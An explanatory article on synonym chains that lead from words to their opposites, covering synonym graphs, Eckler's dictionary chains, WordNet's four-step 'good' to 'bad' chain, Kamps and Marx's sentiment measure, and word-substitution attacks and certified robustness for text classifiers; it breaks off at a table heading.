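# Synonym chains that link words to their antonyms

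## Synonyms, antonyms and word graphs

A synonym chain is a series of words in which each word is a synonym, according to some dictionary or other source, of the word before it. It can start at a word and end at its opposite. *Websterian Synonym Chains* (Eckler, 1988) takes an example from a 1967 book of wordplay: black, dark, obscure, hidden, concealed, snug, comfortable, easy, simple, pure, white. Most of its ten links are hard to object to individually, even though white is not a synonym of black. An obscure corner is a dark one, a snug hideout is well concealed, and a snug armchair is comfortable.

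The effect began as a curiosity for puzzle enthusiasts, but it also occurs in programs that expand word lists by following synonym links and in methods that attack or defend text classifiers by replacing words with synonyms. Explaining it takes a little semantics and graph theory.

### What counts as a synonym

Under the usual substitution test, two words are synonyms if one can replace the other without changing the meaning of the sentence. Hauer and Kondrak (2020), in *Synonymy = Translational Equivalence*, distinguish absolute synonyms, which are interchangeable in every context, from near-synonyms, which are interchangeable only in some. "Gist" and "essence" are near-synonyms, because "essence" can replace "gist" in "the gist of an argument".

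A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. Absolute synonymy is transitive, because if B can replace A in any sentence without changing the meaning, and C can replace B in the same way, then C can also replace A. The two ends of a chain of absolute synonyms therefore mean the same thing, however long the chain is. Near-synonymy is not necessarily transitive, so the meaning can shift along a chain of near-synonyms. Hauer and Kondrak give the counterexample of "accusation", "charge" and "cost". "Charge" can replace "accusation" in a courtroom and "cost" on a bill, but "accusation" and "cost" can't replace each other in either setting.

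Nearly all listed synonyms are near-synonyms. In *Near-Synonymy and Lexical Choice*, Edmonds and Hirst (2002) doubt that absolute synonymy exists, and say that if it does, it is mostly limited to dialect variants and technical terms, such as "groundhog" and "woodchuck". They point out that lexicographers have always used the looser notion. In *Webster's New Dictionary of Synonyms*, synonyms need only have "the same or very nearly the same essential meaning". Because near-synonymy is not transitive, a synonym of a word's synonym may not be a synonym of the word itself.

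### The synonym graph

It helps to draw the words as a network. A synonym graph has words as its nodes, and an edge joins two words when some source lists them, or some program computes them, as synonyms. Suppose a tiny thesaurus covers six words and gives four pairs:

- weightless – light
- light – pale
- pale – white
- sofa – couch

The path length between two words is the number of edges in the shortest chain that joins them. The path length from "weightless" to "white" is three, so the chain contains four words. If the thesaurus also listed "light" and "white" as synonyms, the path length would drop to two. The one-hop neighbours of "light" are its listed synonyms, "weightless" and "pale". Its only two-hop neighbour, a synonym of a synonym, is "white".

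The four words from "weightless" to "white" form a connected component, meaning that chains link each of them to all the others but to no words outside the group. "Sofa" and "couch" form another component. In the transitive closure of the graph, two words are synonyms if a chain of any length joins them. The thesaurus lists only three synonym pairs in the larger component, while the closure contains all six possible pairs, including weightless–white.

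A component of n words contributes n(n − 1)/2 pairs to the closure, and real components can be large. The survey *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* describes a graph that Yook, Jeong and Barabási built in 2001 from the synonyms in the Merriam-Webster dictionary. Of the 23,279 words that had synonyms, 22,311 were in a single component, with an average path length of 4.5. The closure of that component would make about 249 million pairs of words synonymous.

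Dictionary synonym links can also be one-way. Eckler noticed that the second edition of Webster's lists "dark" as a synonym of "black" but not "black" as a synonym of "dark". Strict chain-builders follow links only in the direction listed, so they may need a different route back. Others link two words if either entry mentions the other, which can shorten paths but never lengthen them.

### What makes two words opposites

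According to the linguist Alan Cruse, opposites tend to share many properties and differ saliently along one dimension of meaning. A giant and a dwarf, for example, are both living beings that eat, walk and think, but they differ markedly in height and little else. Mohammad, Dorr and colleagues (2013) take this example from Cruse in *Computing Lexical Contrast*. They use "antonym" only for opposites that are gradable adjectives, such as "long" and "short". The word is commonly used more loosely, including in WordNet, a lexical database that Princeton researchers began building in 1985, where antonym links also join nouns, verbs and adverbs.

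On this view, black and white are closer in meaning than they seem. Both are colour adjectives that fit the same nouns and sentences, so the synonym chain between them only has to change the meaning in one dimension, lightness.

A list of antonyms offers limited protection against synonym chains that link words to their opposites, because it omits many contrasting pairs. *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993) treats antonymy as a relation between particular words, not between meanings. English speakers readily accept rise/fall and ascend/descend as antonyms but hesitate over rise/descend. WordNet therefore records heavy/light as a direct pair but connects "ponderous" to "light" only through its similarity to "heavy". Mohammad and colleagues took word pairs from the "most contrasting word" questions of the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and found that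 more than 90% of the contrasting pairs were not listed as antonyms in WordNet.

### Two ways for meaning to drift

Semantic drift is the loss of the starting word's meaning as a chain grows. It has two sources, and they call for different remedies.

One way a synonym chain can reach an antonym is by switching senses, entering a word by one meaning and leaving by another. In Brian Hayes's example from *The Web of Words* (American Scientist, 1999), "light" is roughly synonymous with both "weightless" and "pale", which are unrelated to each other. Words with several unrelated meanings act as shortcuts across the vocabulary. In *Topology of the conceptual network of language*, Motter, de Moura and colleagues turned an online thesaurus into a graph of 30,244 words and found an average path length of only about 3.2. They attributed this to words like "nature", which links "universe" to "character"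 in two steps.

The other source is small differences that add up without any change of sense. Miller and colleagues grade the adjectives of whiteness as snowy, white, ash-gray, gray, charcoal, black, pitch-black. WordNet does not treat that series as a chain of synonyms, but it shows how small differences add up, since each word is only somewhat darker than the last and the ends are opposites. Attitude can shift in the same way, and faster. Edmonds and Hirst observe that a speaker may describe the same person as "skinny" to be unkind, "thin" to be neutral, or "slim" to be complimentary. All three words describe body shape, but two steps turn criticism into praise, which is a problem for anyone who uses synonyms to sort favourable words from unfavourable ones.

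Real chains often mix sense switches and gradual shifts in meaning. In *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Tosun, Ezerceli and colleagues (2026) describe a Turkish chain that runs from "hot" through "spicy" and "pain" to "depression". The Turkish word for "spicy", *acı*, also means "pain", so the chain switches senses there, while the last step is a matter of degree and association. Marking which sense each link uses would break the chain at *acı*, but it would not help with the shades of white.

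### Dictionaries, synsets and vectors

Synonym graphs come from three kinds of resource. Dictionaries and thesauri are the oldest, and they vary widely in how many synonyms they list for each word. The thesaurus that Motter and colleagues used lists over 100 words per entry on average. Even after they dropped every word without an entry of its own, the remaining words had about 60 neighbours each. The thesaurus's compilers grouped words that express similar concepts, which is a much looser criterion than requiring that one word can replace another in a sentence.

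WordNet groups words into synsets, each a set of words that share one sense. "Board" belongs to both {board, plank} and {board, committee}, and an English speaker can tell which meaning is intended from the other word in each set. By 1993 the database held some 95,600 word forms in about 70,100 synsets. A common word can belong to many synsets. When Hayes wrote in 1999, "light" had 26 senses as an adjective alone.

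Hauer and Kondrak argue that every sense in this scheme belongs to exactly one synset, so synonymy between *senses* is absolute and transitive, even though synonymy between *words* is not. A chain that kept to one sense could therefore never leave the synset it started in. To leave, it has to pass through a word that belongs to two synsets and switch from one sense to the other. The two senses may be very close, though, so the meaning can also change gradually along a WordNet chain.

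Flattening synsets into a graph of words causes the trouble. *Cross Comparison of Synonym Graphs in A Multi Linguistic Context* (2007) does this in the standard way, joining every two words that share a synset without distinguishing between senses. In such a graph, "plank" lies two steps from "committee".

Word vectors can be used to find synonyms without lexicographers. A program reads a large body of text and assigns each word a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words from similar contexts get similar vectors. A word's nearest neighbours are the words whose vectors point in nearly the same direction, and they can serve as computed synonyms. But opposites also occur in similar contexts. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold". Mohammad and colleagues found that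 strongly contrasting pairs had a higher average similarity of context than synonyms did. Newer models still have this problem. According to Tosun and colleagues, requiring a higher similarity score often fails to keep opposites out, and they trained a separate classifier to tell synonyms from antonyms.

Counter-fitting is an earlier repair, and several of the attacks and defences on text classifiers depend on it. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, start from finished vectors and a list of known synonym and antonym pairs. They measure the distance d between two words as one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and then adjust all the vectors to make the sum of three penalties as small as possible:

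- For each listed antonym pair, max(0, 1 − d). The penalty disappears once the two vectors are at least at right angles.
- For each listed synonym pair, d itself, which pulls the two words together.
- For each pair of words that were close neighbours in the original space, max(0, d − d₀), where d₀ is their original distance. This keeps old neighbours from moving apart and so preserves what the vectors had learned from text.

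The procedure used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs, and took under two minutes on a laptop. Before it was applied, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in one widely used set of vectors were "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". Afterwards, the antonyms "cheaper" and "inexpensive" were no longer among the five. The vectors' correlation with human similarity ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.58, and that of a second, stronger set rose from 0.69 to 0.74.

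Mrkšić and colleagues looked at 17 of the worst errors in the stronger set and found that counter-fitting had fixed only eight. Five of those eight were pairs that appeared on neither list, so the benefit extends beyond the listed pairs. "Groom" and "bride" were among the errors that remained. The penalties also apply only to the distance between two words, so they don't restrict where a series of short hops from neighbour to neighbour can end up.

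### Classifiers, attacks and certificates

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a text, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review. In a word-substitution attack, someone replaces words in the text with similar ones and tries to change the classifier's label without changing the label a human reader would give. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) describes a review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than", which a classifier correctly labelled negative. Changing "found" to "discovered" changed the label to positive.

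A proper study has to define which substitutions the attacker may make. Each word in the text gets a substitution set, which contains the word itself and its allowed replacements. The number of allowed versions of a text is the product of the sizes of these sets, and for the film reviews that Jia and colleagues used, the median was 10³¹. An attacker can search only a tiny part of that space, so if one search finds no version that fools the classifier, a better search still might.

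A certificate is a proof that the classifier's output stays the same for every text the substitution sets allow. Jia and colleagues obtain theirs with interval bound propagation. For each position in the text, the method records the lowest and highest value of each vector coordinate across the words in the substitution set. It then computes, layer by layer, bounds on the values the network could produce from those ranges. If even the worst final value gives the right label, no allowed text can change it. The ranges also cover combinations of numbers that match no actual word, so the method can fail to certify a text that is safe, but it never certifies an unsafe one.

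Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that a classifier labels correctly and with a certificate. Under the attack, an ordinarily trained network of one common type labelled 7.9% of reviews correctly, and its certified accuracy was 0.1%. When Jia and colleagues trained the same type of network to keep its worst-case bounds small, these figures rose to 75.0% and 74.2%, but the training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

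All of these figures depend on the substitution sets. Jia and colleagues drew theirs from each word's eight nearest neighbours in counter-fitted vectors to keep antonyms out. If the set for "good" contained "bad", a certificate for a film review containing "good" would prove that the classifier gives the review the same label when "bad" replaces "good".

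## Chains built from dictionaries and thesauri

The chain from "black" to "white" comes from *Beyond Language*, a 1967 book by the puzzle writer Dmitri Borgmann. He also gave a chain from "ugly" to "beautiful": ugly, offensive, insulting, insolent, proud, lordly, stately, grand, gorgeous, beautiful. Most of its nine links involve no obvious change of sense. An insolent person is proud, a proud person may be lordly, and a lordly house is stately. The words shift from criticism to praise somewhere around "proud", which can describe a fault or a merit.

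Borgmann named no source for his links beyond "dictionary investigation". When Eckler checked the first chain two decades later, he found that neither of the two large Merriam-Webster dictionaries supports all of it. Webster's Third lacks three of the ten links (black–dark, concealed–snug and pure–white), and Webster's Second lacks three others (comfortable–easy, easy–simple and simple–pure). The comfortable–easy gap is minor, since Webster's Second does equate the nouns "ease" and "comfort". The chain therefore works only if links may come from either dictionary, which makes the game easier.

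### Hardin's computer and Eckler's rules

The first large batch of chains came from Ron Hardin, a research scientist at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey. He used a computer to build several thousand from *The New Collins Thesaurus*, and A. K. Dewdney described the results in his August 1987 column for Scientific American. According to Eckler, the ten chains in the column had four to seven steps, but the "great majority" of Hardin's chains supposedly had no more than three.

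Eckler concluded that Collins defines synonyms more loosely than Webster's does, and he proposed stricter rules. Every link had to come from a single dictionary, the ninth edition of Merriam-Webster's Collegiate, and every word had to be an adjective with its own main entry. He followed links only in the direction listed, so each pair of opposites needed a separate chain in each direction.

The Collegiate has two kinds of synonym link. Some entries end with a list of synonyms that the dictionary discusses as a group, and these links always run both ways. Other links are cross-references, which appear in small capitals within a definition, and most run one way. In the chains below, "=" marks a two-way link and "→" a one-way link.

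Eckler's chain from "true" to "false" runs true → just = fair = beautiful = pretty → artful → artificial → sham → false. It has eight steps and two clear sense switches. "Fair" means impartial in its link to "just" but good-looking in its link to "beautiful". "Pretty" also means good-looking in its link to "beautiful", but its link to "artful" uses an older sense, close to "clever". After that the meaning shifts more gradually, from skill to artifice to fakery.

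The return chain has nine steps: false → unwise → foolish = simple → unconditional → absolute → positive → real → genuine → true. The clearest change of meaning is at "simple", which shifts from "simple-minded" to "unqualified". The links from "absolute" onwards are surprisingly strong, since a scandal can be called an absolute, positive, real, genuine or true disgrace with little difference in meaning. The problem is the first link, which uses "false" to mean "unwise", as in "a false move", rather than in the sense opposite to "true".

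Eckler built chains for two more pairs, and the counts vary a good deal:

| Chain | Steps | Two-way links | One-way links |
|---|---|---|---|
| true to false | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| false to true | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| bad to good | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| good to bad | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| light to dark | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| dark to light | 8 | 6 | 2 |

The chain from "dark" to "light" runs dark = obscure = vague → vacant = empty → foolish = simple = easy = light. "Easy" and "light" are synonyms when they describe work, but that sense of "light" is not the opposite of "dark". A program that stores words without their senses would still count the chain as a success.

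### Two questions Eckler left open

Eckler asked whether a chain made only of two-way links could join a pair of opposites, and whether his chains were longer than necessary. He thought a computer could answer both questions, since the Collegiate existed in machine-readable form. Nobody seems to have published an answer for that dictionary. The author index of Word Ways, the journal that printed his article, runs to early 2002 and lists no later title on synonym chains, although an answer could have appeared in a letter or a column.

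The chain from "dark" to "light" comes closest to being fully two-way, with only two one-way links to replace. But even a fully two-way chain would be little better evidence that its ends mean the same thing. Eckler's examples include the run good = clever = cunning = sly = furtive, which goes from praise to suspicion in four two-way steps. Another two-way run, foolish = simple = easy, uses "simple" in two different senses.

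In *A Tool for Investigating the Synonymy Relation in a Sense Disambiguated Thesaurus* (1988), Chodorow, Ravin and Sachar of IBM analysed an electronic version of the Collins thesaurus that Hardin had used. It had 16,794 entries and 287,136 listed synonyms, and 62% of the links ran one way only. For example, "part" listed "department", but "department" did not list "part". This is another reason not to read too much into the direction of a link.

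By the thesaurus's own standard this should not happen. Its compilers wrote that they entered a synonym only if it was "fully substitutable for the headword in a sensible English sentence". If "department" can replace "part" in some sentence, then "part" can go back into the same sentence. So why were so many links one-way? Some led to phrases or rare words that had no entry of their own, such as "digs" under "quarters". For the rest, Chodorow and colleagues estimated the causes from fifty random entries:

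- About 68% looked like oversights. "Assembly" listed "throng", but "throng" listed only related words such as "assemblage" and "multitude".
- In 18%, a general word listed a more specific one, as "book" listed "manual".
- In 8%, a main sense of one word matched a minor sense of the other. "Say" listed "add", but the entry for "add" covered only arithmetic.
- The remaining 6% were inconsistencies of form, such as "record" in one entry and "records" in another.

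Only the second and third causes, which account for about a quarter of these cases, involve meaning. In Collins, a missing return link usually meant that an editor had left something out. The Collegiate's cross-references may be different, because they help define a word and don't just list alternatives.

The compilers' standard also helps to explain why Collins produced such short chains. It requires only one sensible sentence in which the replacement works, so a word with six senses can collect synonyms for all six. Chodorow and colleagues found just 27 sets of words, such as cemetery/necropolis and triad/trinity/trio, in which all the links were two-way and transitive.

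### Keeping the senses apart

A natural remedy is to record which sense each link uses. In *Computer-Aided Research on Synonymy and Antonymy* (1969), Edmundson and Epstein argued that synonymy is a relation between two words *in a specified sense*, and wrote axioms for it. Within one sense, synonymy is transitive, no word is its own antonym, and an antonym of a word is also an antonym of that word's synonyms.

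These axioms rule out chains between opposites within a single sense. Suppose such a chain linked two antonyms, x and y. By transitivity, x and y would also be synonyms. Since x is an antonym of y, it would have to be an antonym of all y's synonyms, including x itself, which the axioms forbid.

Edmundson and Epstein wrote programs to test how well a real dictionary, *Webster's New Dictionary of Synonyms*, fitted the axioms. They could type in only small samples, but one of these happens to cover the word on which several of the chains above depend. Their output separated "simple" into four senses:

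- pure, absolute, sheer
- easy, facile, light, effortless, smooth
- natural, ingenuous, naive, unsophisticated, artless
- foolish, silly, fatuous, asinine

Borgmann's chain to "white" goes from "easy" to "simple" to "pure". Eckler's chain from "dark" to "light" includes the sequence "foolish", "simple", "easy", and his chain from "false" to "true" includes "foolish", "simple", "unconditional". Separating these four senses of "simple" would break all three chains at that word. It would have less effect on the more gradual chain from "ugly" to "beautiful".

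Chodorow and colleagues tried the remedy on a whole thesaurus. They first ignored word senses and started from the noun "house", collecting the words its entry listed and the words whose entries listed "house". They repeated this for every new word. The process ran out of new words at the eleventh level, having collected 89% of the nouns in the thesaurus.

Collins numbers the senses of each headword but doesn't mark which sense of a listed synonym is meant, so they next used a program to work this out by comparing lists. "Dense" has "dull" and "stupid" together under its second sense, and "dull" has "dense" and "stupid" together under its first, so the program matched those two senses. It assigned a sense to 81% of the synonyms that had their own entries.

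They then started again from "house" in the sense of a dwelling, following only links between senses. This time they reached 85% of the noun senses, hardly an improvement. They attributed this to how the thesaurus divided senses. One sense of "building", for instance, mixed the act of building with the object built and its design, so a chain could change meaning within a single numbered sense. Dropping links that rested on a single shared synonym lowered the figure only to 76%.

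A different kind of rule worked much better. The program accepted a new word sense only if its synonyms included at least two of the one-hop or two-hop neighbours of "house". With this rule, the process stopped at the fourth level with 173 noun senses, or 1.4% of the total. The rule kept "mansion", "lodging" and "apartment" and removed "skeleton", "anatomy" and "method", but it also kept "environment" and "scene".

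The earlier fixes checked each link separately, whereas the pruning rule compared every new word with the start of the chain. The rule may be less effective at excluding antonyms, because they often share neighbours with the starting word. "House" has no obvious antonym, so this trial could not test that.

### Why some sources give shorter chains

The number of synonyms per word largely determines how long chains need to be. If every word has k neighbours, at most about kⁿ words lie n steps away, so reaching all N words in a graph takes at least roughly log N / log k steps. In Collins, each entry listed about 13 synonyms with their own entries. At most about 2,200 words could be reached in three steps and about 28,600 in four, which is more than the thesaurus contains. With only three synonyms per word, covering a vocabulary of 20,000 would take at least nine steps.

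This is a rough guide, because synonym lists overlap, which makes real paths longer. But it fits the averages given earlier, about 3.2 steps in the thesaurus, with about 60 neighbours per word, and 4.5 in the Merriam-Webster dictionary. It also makes Hardin's short chains unsurprising, especially since words like "good" and "light" have many senses and probably longer synonym lists than most words.

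When a thesaurus links words very loosely, path length can be almost useless as a measure of meaning. In *Sentiment analysis using word distances* (2014), Kaygun counted the steps between words in the Moby thesaurus, treating every link as two-way. He hoped that a word's distance from "fear" or "anger" would indicate its emotional content. His table gives the distances from 22 test words to nine words for feelings, and 194 of the 198 pairs are two or three steps apart. "Cat" and "violence" are both two steps from "anger", and "ugly" and "beauty" are both three steps from "disgust".

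Chodorow and colleagues had a similar use in mind for SYNCHAIN, a program that expands the synonyms of two word senses level by level until the two sets meet. "Apartment" and "house" met immediately, at "place", while "apartment" and "suit" in the sense of clothing had not met after three levels. The researchers wanted such distances to help a parser determine that "in a white suit" doesn't describe the apartment in "the man visited the apartment in a white suit". Using distances this way is more plausible with SYNCHAIN than with Moby, because SYNCHAIN keeps senses separate and searches only a few levels deep.

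Some paths are very long. In 2011, Wolfram's *The Distance between “Zero” and “Hero”* turned the company's WordData dictionary into a synonym graph by merging all the senses of each word and leaving out phrases. The largest connected component had just under 20,000 words, and the next largest had 37. The greatest distance between two connected words, measured by the shortest path, was 24 steps, for example from "dejectedness" to "expiate". Eckler had also asked which two words in a dictionary's network were farthest apart, and this answers that question for a different source with two-way links. Some chains between opposites were very short and others quite long.

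Even in that kind of graph, the number of reachable words grows quickly. Wolfram's *Synonyms and Antonyms*, a software documentation page, starts with the eight longest words in the Gettysburg Address and repeatedly looks up synonyms of synonyms. Within a few rounds the lists typically cover a large part of the dictionary, and they eventually include antonyms of the starting word. Two steps can be enough to lose the original meaning. For example, Wolfram|Alpha's *Yes, That's Dumb* (2009) gives "dim" as a synonym of "dumb", and "black" as a synonym of "dim".

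The number of steps therefore depends on the source and the rules. Eckler took 20 steps to get from "good" to "bad", while the best-known figure for WordNet is four. His chain may not be the shortest in the Collegiate, but he was also limited to adjectives and could not follow links backwards.

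## WordNet: four steps from "good" to "bad"

The four-step figure is an incidental result from *Words with Attitude* (2002), by the Amsterdam researchers Kamps and Marx. They hoped a program could count synonym links in WordNet to tell whether a text expresses a favourable or an unfavourable attitude.

Psychologists already measured such attitudes by asking people. In the 1950s, Charles Osgood and his collaborators had subjects rate words on scales between opposite adjectives, such as good–bad, strong–weak or serious–humorous. Three factors explained most of the variation in the ratings: evaluation (good–bad), potency (strong–weak) and activity (active–passive). Evaluation explained the most. But panels of raters are slow and expensive, and Kamps and Marx were thinking of documents across the whole internet. If synonyms have similar meanings, the number of steps from a word to "good" might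 replace the panel's ratings.

### Finding the chain

Kamps and Marx use a synonym graph built from WordNet, in which an edge joins any two words that share a synset. They call the length of the shortest path between two words the *minimal path length*. Like WordNet, they keep the parts of speech separate, so a chain of adjectives can't pass through a noun.

In *Visualizing WordNet Structure*, Kamps describes a script that starts from one word and collects all its synonyms, then all of theirs, and so on, discarding any word it has already found. The number of the round in which a word first appears is its minimal path length from the starting word. Starting from the verb "be", the script reached "live" in one step, "endure" in two, "suffer" in three and "lose" in four.

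The first results for adjectives looked promising. "Proper" is two steps from "good", by way of "right". "Neat" is three steps away and "noble" four. But "bad" is also four steps from "good":

good – sound – heavy – big – bad

Several chains of the same length exist, so Kamps and Marx did not attribute this to a mistake in the database. They thought it was partly because the two adjectives apply so widely. In WordNet 1.7, the version they used, "good" had 25 senses and 35 synonyms, and "bad" had 14 senses and 15 synonyms.

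### The chain sense by sense

Kamps and Marx printed the chain without its synsets, but current versions of WordNet show them. The *lexical matrix*, which Miller and colleagues used to explain WordNet's design, is a convenient way to lay them out. Each column is a word, each row is a meaning, and a mark shows that the word can express that meaning. Words with marks in the same row are synonyms, and a word with more than one mark in its column has more than one sense.

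The chain uses this part of the matrix. The top and bottom rows are the senses in which "good" and "bad" are antonyms.

| Meaning | good | sound | heavy | big | bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| having desirable or positive qualities | x | | | | |
| in excellent physical condition | x | x | | | |
| (of sleep) deep and complete | | x | x | | |
| prodigious | | | x | x | |
| very intense | | | | x | x |
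| having undesirable or negative qualities | | | | | x |

The first two links appear in Open English Wordnet (2024), a successor to the Princeton database. It puts "good" and "sound" in a synset about health, whose examples include good teeth, and "sound" and "heavy" in one about sleep, along with "profound" and "wakeless". The other two links appear in HyperDic's *big*, an entry in an online dictionary based on WordNet. "Heavy" and "big" both describe people who do something on a large scale, such as a heavy investor or a big eater. "Big" and "bad" both describe intensity, as in a big rage or a bad headache.

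Each of the three middle words therefore changes meaning along the chain. "Sound" is a synonym of "good" when it describes health, but of "heavy" when it describes deep sleep. "Heavy" is a synonym of "big" when it describes eating and spending, and "big" is a synonym of "bad" when it describes strong feelings.

The chain loses the positive meaning of "good" early. Sound teeth are good teeth, but heavy sleep is just deep sleep. From there on, the links are about quantity: how deeply someone sleeps, how much someone eats, how much a head hurts. "Bad" joins the chain as another word for a large amount. WordNet's examples of this sense are all unwelcome things, such as shocks, storms and earthquakes, which may be why "bad" can express intensity there.

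WordNet's direct antonym link runs from "good" in the top row of the table to "bad" in the bottom row. Open English Wordnet lists "good" alone in its synset, and HyperDic lists "bad" alone in the opposite one, so neither sense has a synonym. A synonym chain from "good" to "bad" in these versions therefore has to start from another sense of "good", such as the one for teeth, and end at another sense of "bad", such as the one for headaches. The moral sense of "good", which WordNet pairs with "evil", has no synonyms either.

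Several of the remaining senses of "good" and "bad" form opposite pairs. Meat can be good (unspoiled) or bad (spoiled), money can be good (honest, meaning not forged) or bad (forged), and a body can be good (sound) or bad (unsound). This fits Cruse's account of opposites as words that share most of their properties. But these pairs don't shorten the chain, because "unspoiled" and "spoiled" are no more synonymous than "good" and "bad". The chain gets from "good" to "bad" through neutral words for size and strength.

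### Counting sense switches

Hauer and Kondrak's argument implies that a chain has to switch senses to leave its first synset. Each switch is a move to a different row of the matrix, so the switches can be counted.

In a shortest chain in WordNet, every inner word must switch senses, so a chain of n steps contains exactly n − 1 switches. If two neighbouring links used the same synset, the first word of the first link and the last word of the second would both belong to it. A single link could then join them, and the chain could be shortened by dropping the word in between.

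For "good" and "bad" that means three switches, at "sound", "heavy" and "big". Kamps and Marx also measured the pairs that stand for Osgood's other two factors. "Strong" and "weak" are six steps apart, with five switches, and "active" and "passive" are twelve steps apart, with eleven.

Minimal path length in WordNet is therefore the number of changes of sense plus one, which is a strange basis for measuring similarity. A word with many senses offers many places to switch, so it will be close to many other words, whatever they mean.

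The count treats all switches between senses alike, although some are much bigger than others. "Sound" switches from describing teeth to describing sleep, but the two senses of "big" are so close that many dictionaries would probably not separate them. A rule that allowed switches between closely related senses would therefore permit some gradual drift in meaning.

### One component for all three pairs

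Kamps and Marx ran the script from "good" and "bad" until it found no new words. It collected 5,410 adjectives, or 25.32% of the 21,365 in WordNet 1.7. Starting from "strong" and "weak", or from "active" and "passive", produced the same 5,410 words.

Kamps, Marx and colleagues (2004), in *Using WordNet to Measure Semantic Orientations of Adjectives*, gave a slightly different count, 5,427, and added figures for the other parts of speech:

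| Part of speech | Largest component | Share of all such words | Second largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 10,922 | 10% | 52 |
| Verbs | 6,365 | 57% | 14 |
| Adjectives | 5,427 | 25% | 30 |
| Adverbs | 64 | – | 61 |

Kamps and Marx thought that the adjective component had "a special status", because it contains all the important adjectives for expressing emotion and attitude. They called its members "words with attitude". But the component may not be special. The table shows that nouns and verbs also have one giant component and then nothing of any size, and Kamps and colleagues point out that random graphs do too once they have enough edges. Common words tend to have many senses, and words with many senses are the most likely to end up in the giant component. This may explain why it contains words for attitudes, which tend to be common, as well as words like "heavy" and "big".

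Still, membership in the component is slightly informative. An adjective outside it has no chain to "good" or to "bad", and Kamps and Marx treated all such words as neutral.

### Why distance from "good" fails

"Good" and "bad" are four steps apart, which limits what we can learn from a word's distance to either one. We write d(w, good) for the number of steps from a word w to "good", and suppose it equals n.

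One way to get from w to "bad" is to go to "good" first and then follow the four-step chain. This takes n + 4 steps, so the shortest route takes at most that many. In the same way, one route from w to "good" goes through "bad" and takes d(w, bad) + 4 steps. No route can be shorter than n, so d(w, bad) is at least n − 4. Together:

n − 4 ≤ d(w, bad) ≤ n + 4

A word fifteen steps from "good" is therefore between eleven and nineteen steps from "bad". For remote words like this, the distance from "good" mostly measures how far the word is from the well-connected middle of the graph, where both reference words are, and has little to do with goodness.

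Being close to "good" also guarantees little about a word's distance from "bad". If w is n steps from "good", then d(w, bad) is at least 4 − n, because no chain from "good" to "bad" is shorter than four steps. This second lower limit puts any listed synonym of "good" at least three steps from "bad", so it is closer to "good". A word two steps from "good" can be just as close to "bad", as "heavy" is. A word three steps from "good" can be a direct synonym of "bad", as "big" is.

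Distance from "good" is also a poor measure of how favourable a word is. "Noble" and "bad" are both four steps away, so they get the same score. Anyone who compiles a list of favourable words by following synonyms of synonyms has the same problem from the second step on.

### Subtracting one distance from the other

Kamps and Marx found a way to turn the bound to their advantage. Any word with a chain to "good" also has a chain to "bad", so they could compare the two distances. Their measure, EVA (for Osgood's evaluative factor), is

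EVA(w) = (d(w, bad) − d(w, good)) / d(good, bad)

Because of the bound, the numerator lies between −4 and 4, so dividing it by four gives a score between −1, for words on the "bad" side, and 1, for words on the "good" side. In the table below, the distances for "sound", "heavy" and "big" follow from their places on the chain, since any part of a shortest chain is itself a shortest chain. Kamps and Marx give the other distances, except the one for "honest", which comes from the 2004 paper.

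| Word | Steps to "good" | Steps to "bad" | EVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| proper | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| honest | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| sound | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| noble | 4 | 5 | 0.25 |
| neat | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| heavy | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| big | 3 | 1 | −0.5 |
| bad | 4 | 0 | −1 |

"Noble" now scores well above "bad", the improvement Kamps and Marx wanted, but some of the other scores are odd. A word gets the full score of 1 only if one of its shortest routes to "bad" goes through "good". "Proper" meets this condition. "Sound" links directly to "good" but scores only 0.5, because it has a shorter route to "bad" that bypasses "good". "Neat" is usually a compliment, but it scores zero, the same as "heavy". "Big" scores -0.5, though it isn't a negative word.

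The formula works for any two connected reference words. With "strong" and "weak" it gives a potency score, and with "active" and "passive" an activity score. "Proper" scores 0.50 for potency and 0.09 for activity. (With a distance of twelve, every activity score should be a multiple of 1/12, and the nearest is 0.083. A distance of eleven would give 0.091, so one of the published figures may be slightly off.)

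Using only synonym links avoids two problems with other distance measures. Most measures of the time relied on WordNet's "is a kind of" hierarchy, which covers nouns and verbs but not adjectives. Hirst and St-Onge's measure used every type of link, but it counted antonymy as a strong connection. That would put "good" right next to "bad" and remove the contrast that EVA depends on.

Kamps and Marx scored a whole text by adding up the scores of its words, and counted every unscored word as zero, including all nouns and verbs. They tried this informally on posts from internet discussion sites. The scores for individual posts were often wrong, partly because short texts contain few of the scored adjectives, but the errors seemed to cancel out over larger sets. The totals also leaned favourable. The method made no allowance for negation, so "not good" counted as praise.

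As further evidence for the measure, Kamps and Marx reported that the scores of all 5,410 adjectives added up to only −48.25, or −0.0089 per word, even though "good" has more than twice as many synonyms as "bad". They took this as indirect support for a claim Osgood had been unable to demonstrate, that his pairs of adjectives are true psychological opposites, equally far from a neutral centre.

That seems too generous. Multiplying the total by four converts it back into steps, and the distances to "bad" add up to 193 steps fewer than the distances to "good". Over 5,410 words, the average difference is about 0.04 steps, so "good" and "bad" are about equally central in the graph. Any two equally central words would give a balanced total, even if they weren't opposites and the individual scores had nothing to do with praise or blame.

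### The test against human judgments

The 2004 paper has a better test, which uses the General Inquirer, a content-analysis system from the 1960s. The system includes lists of positive and negative words, strong and weak words, and active and passive words. The lists go back to a project in which three or more judges decided which of these dimensions applied to each of 3,000 common English words. Kamps and colleagues took the adjectives that appeared both in these lists and in the WordNet component, and checked whether their scores fell on the right side of zero. They then repeated the test with a wider neutral band, leaving out every word that scored between −0.25 and 0.25.

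| Factor | Adjectives | Correct | Correct with wider neutral band |
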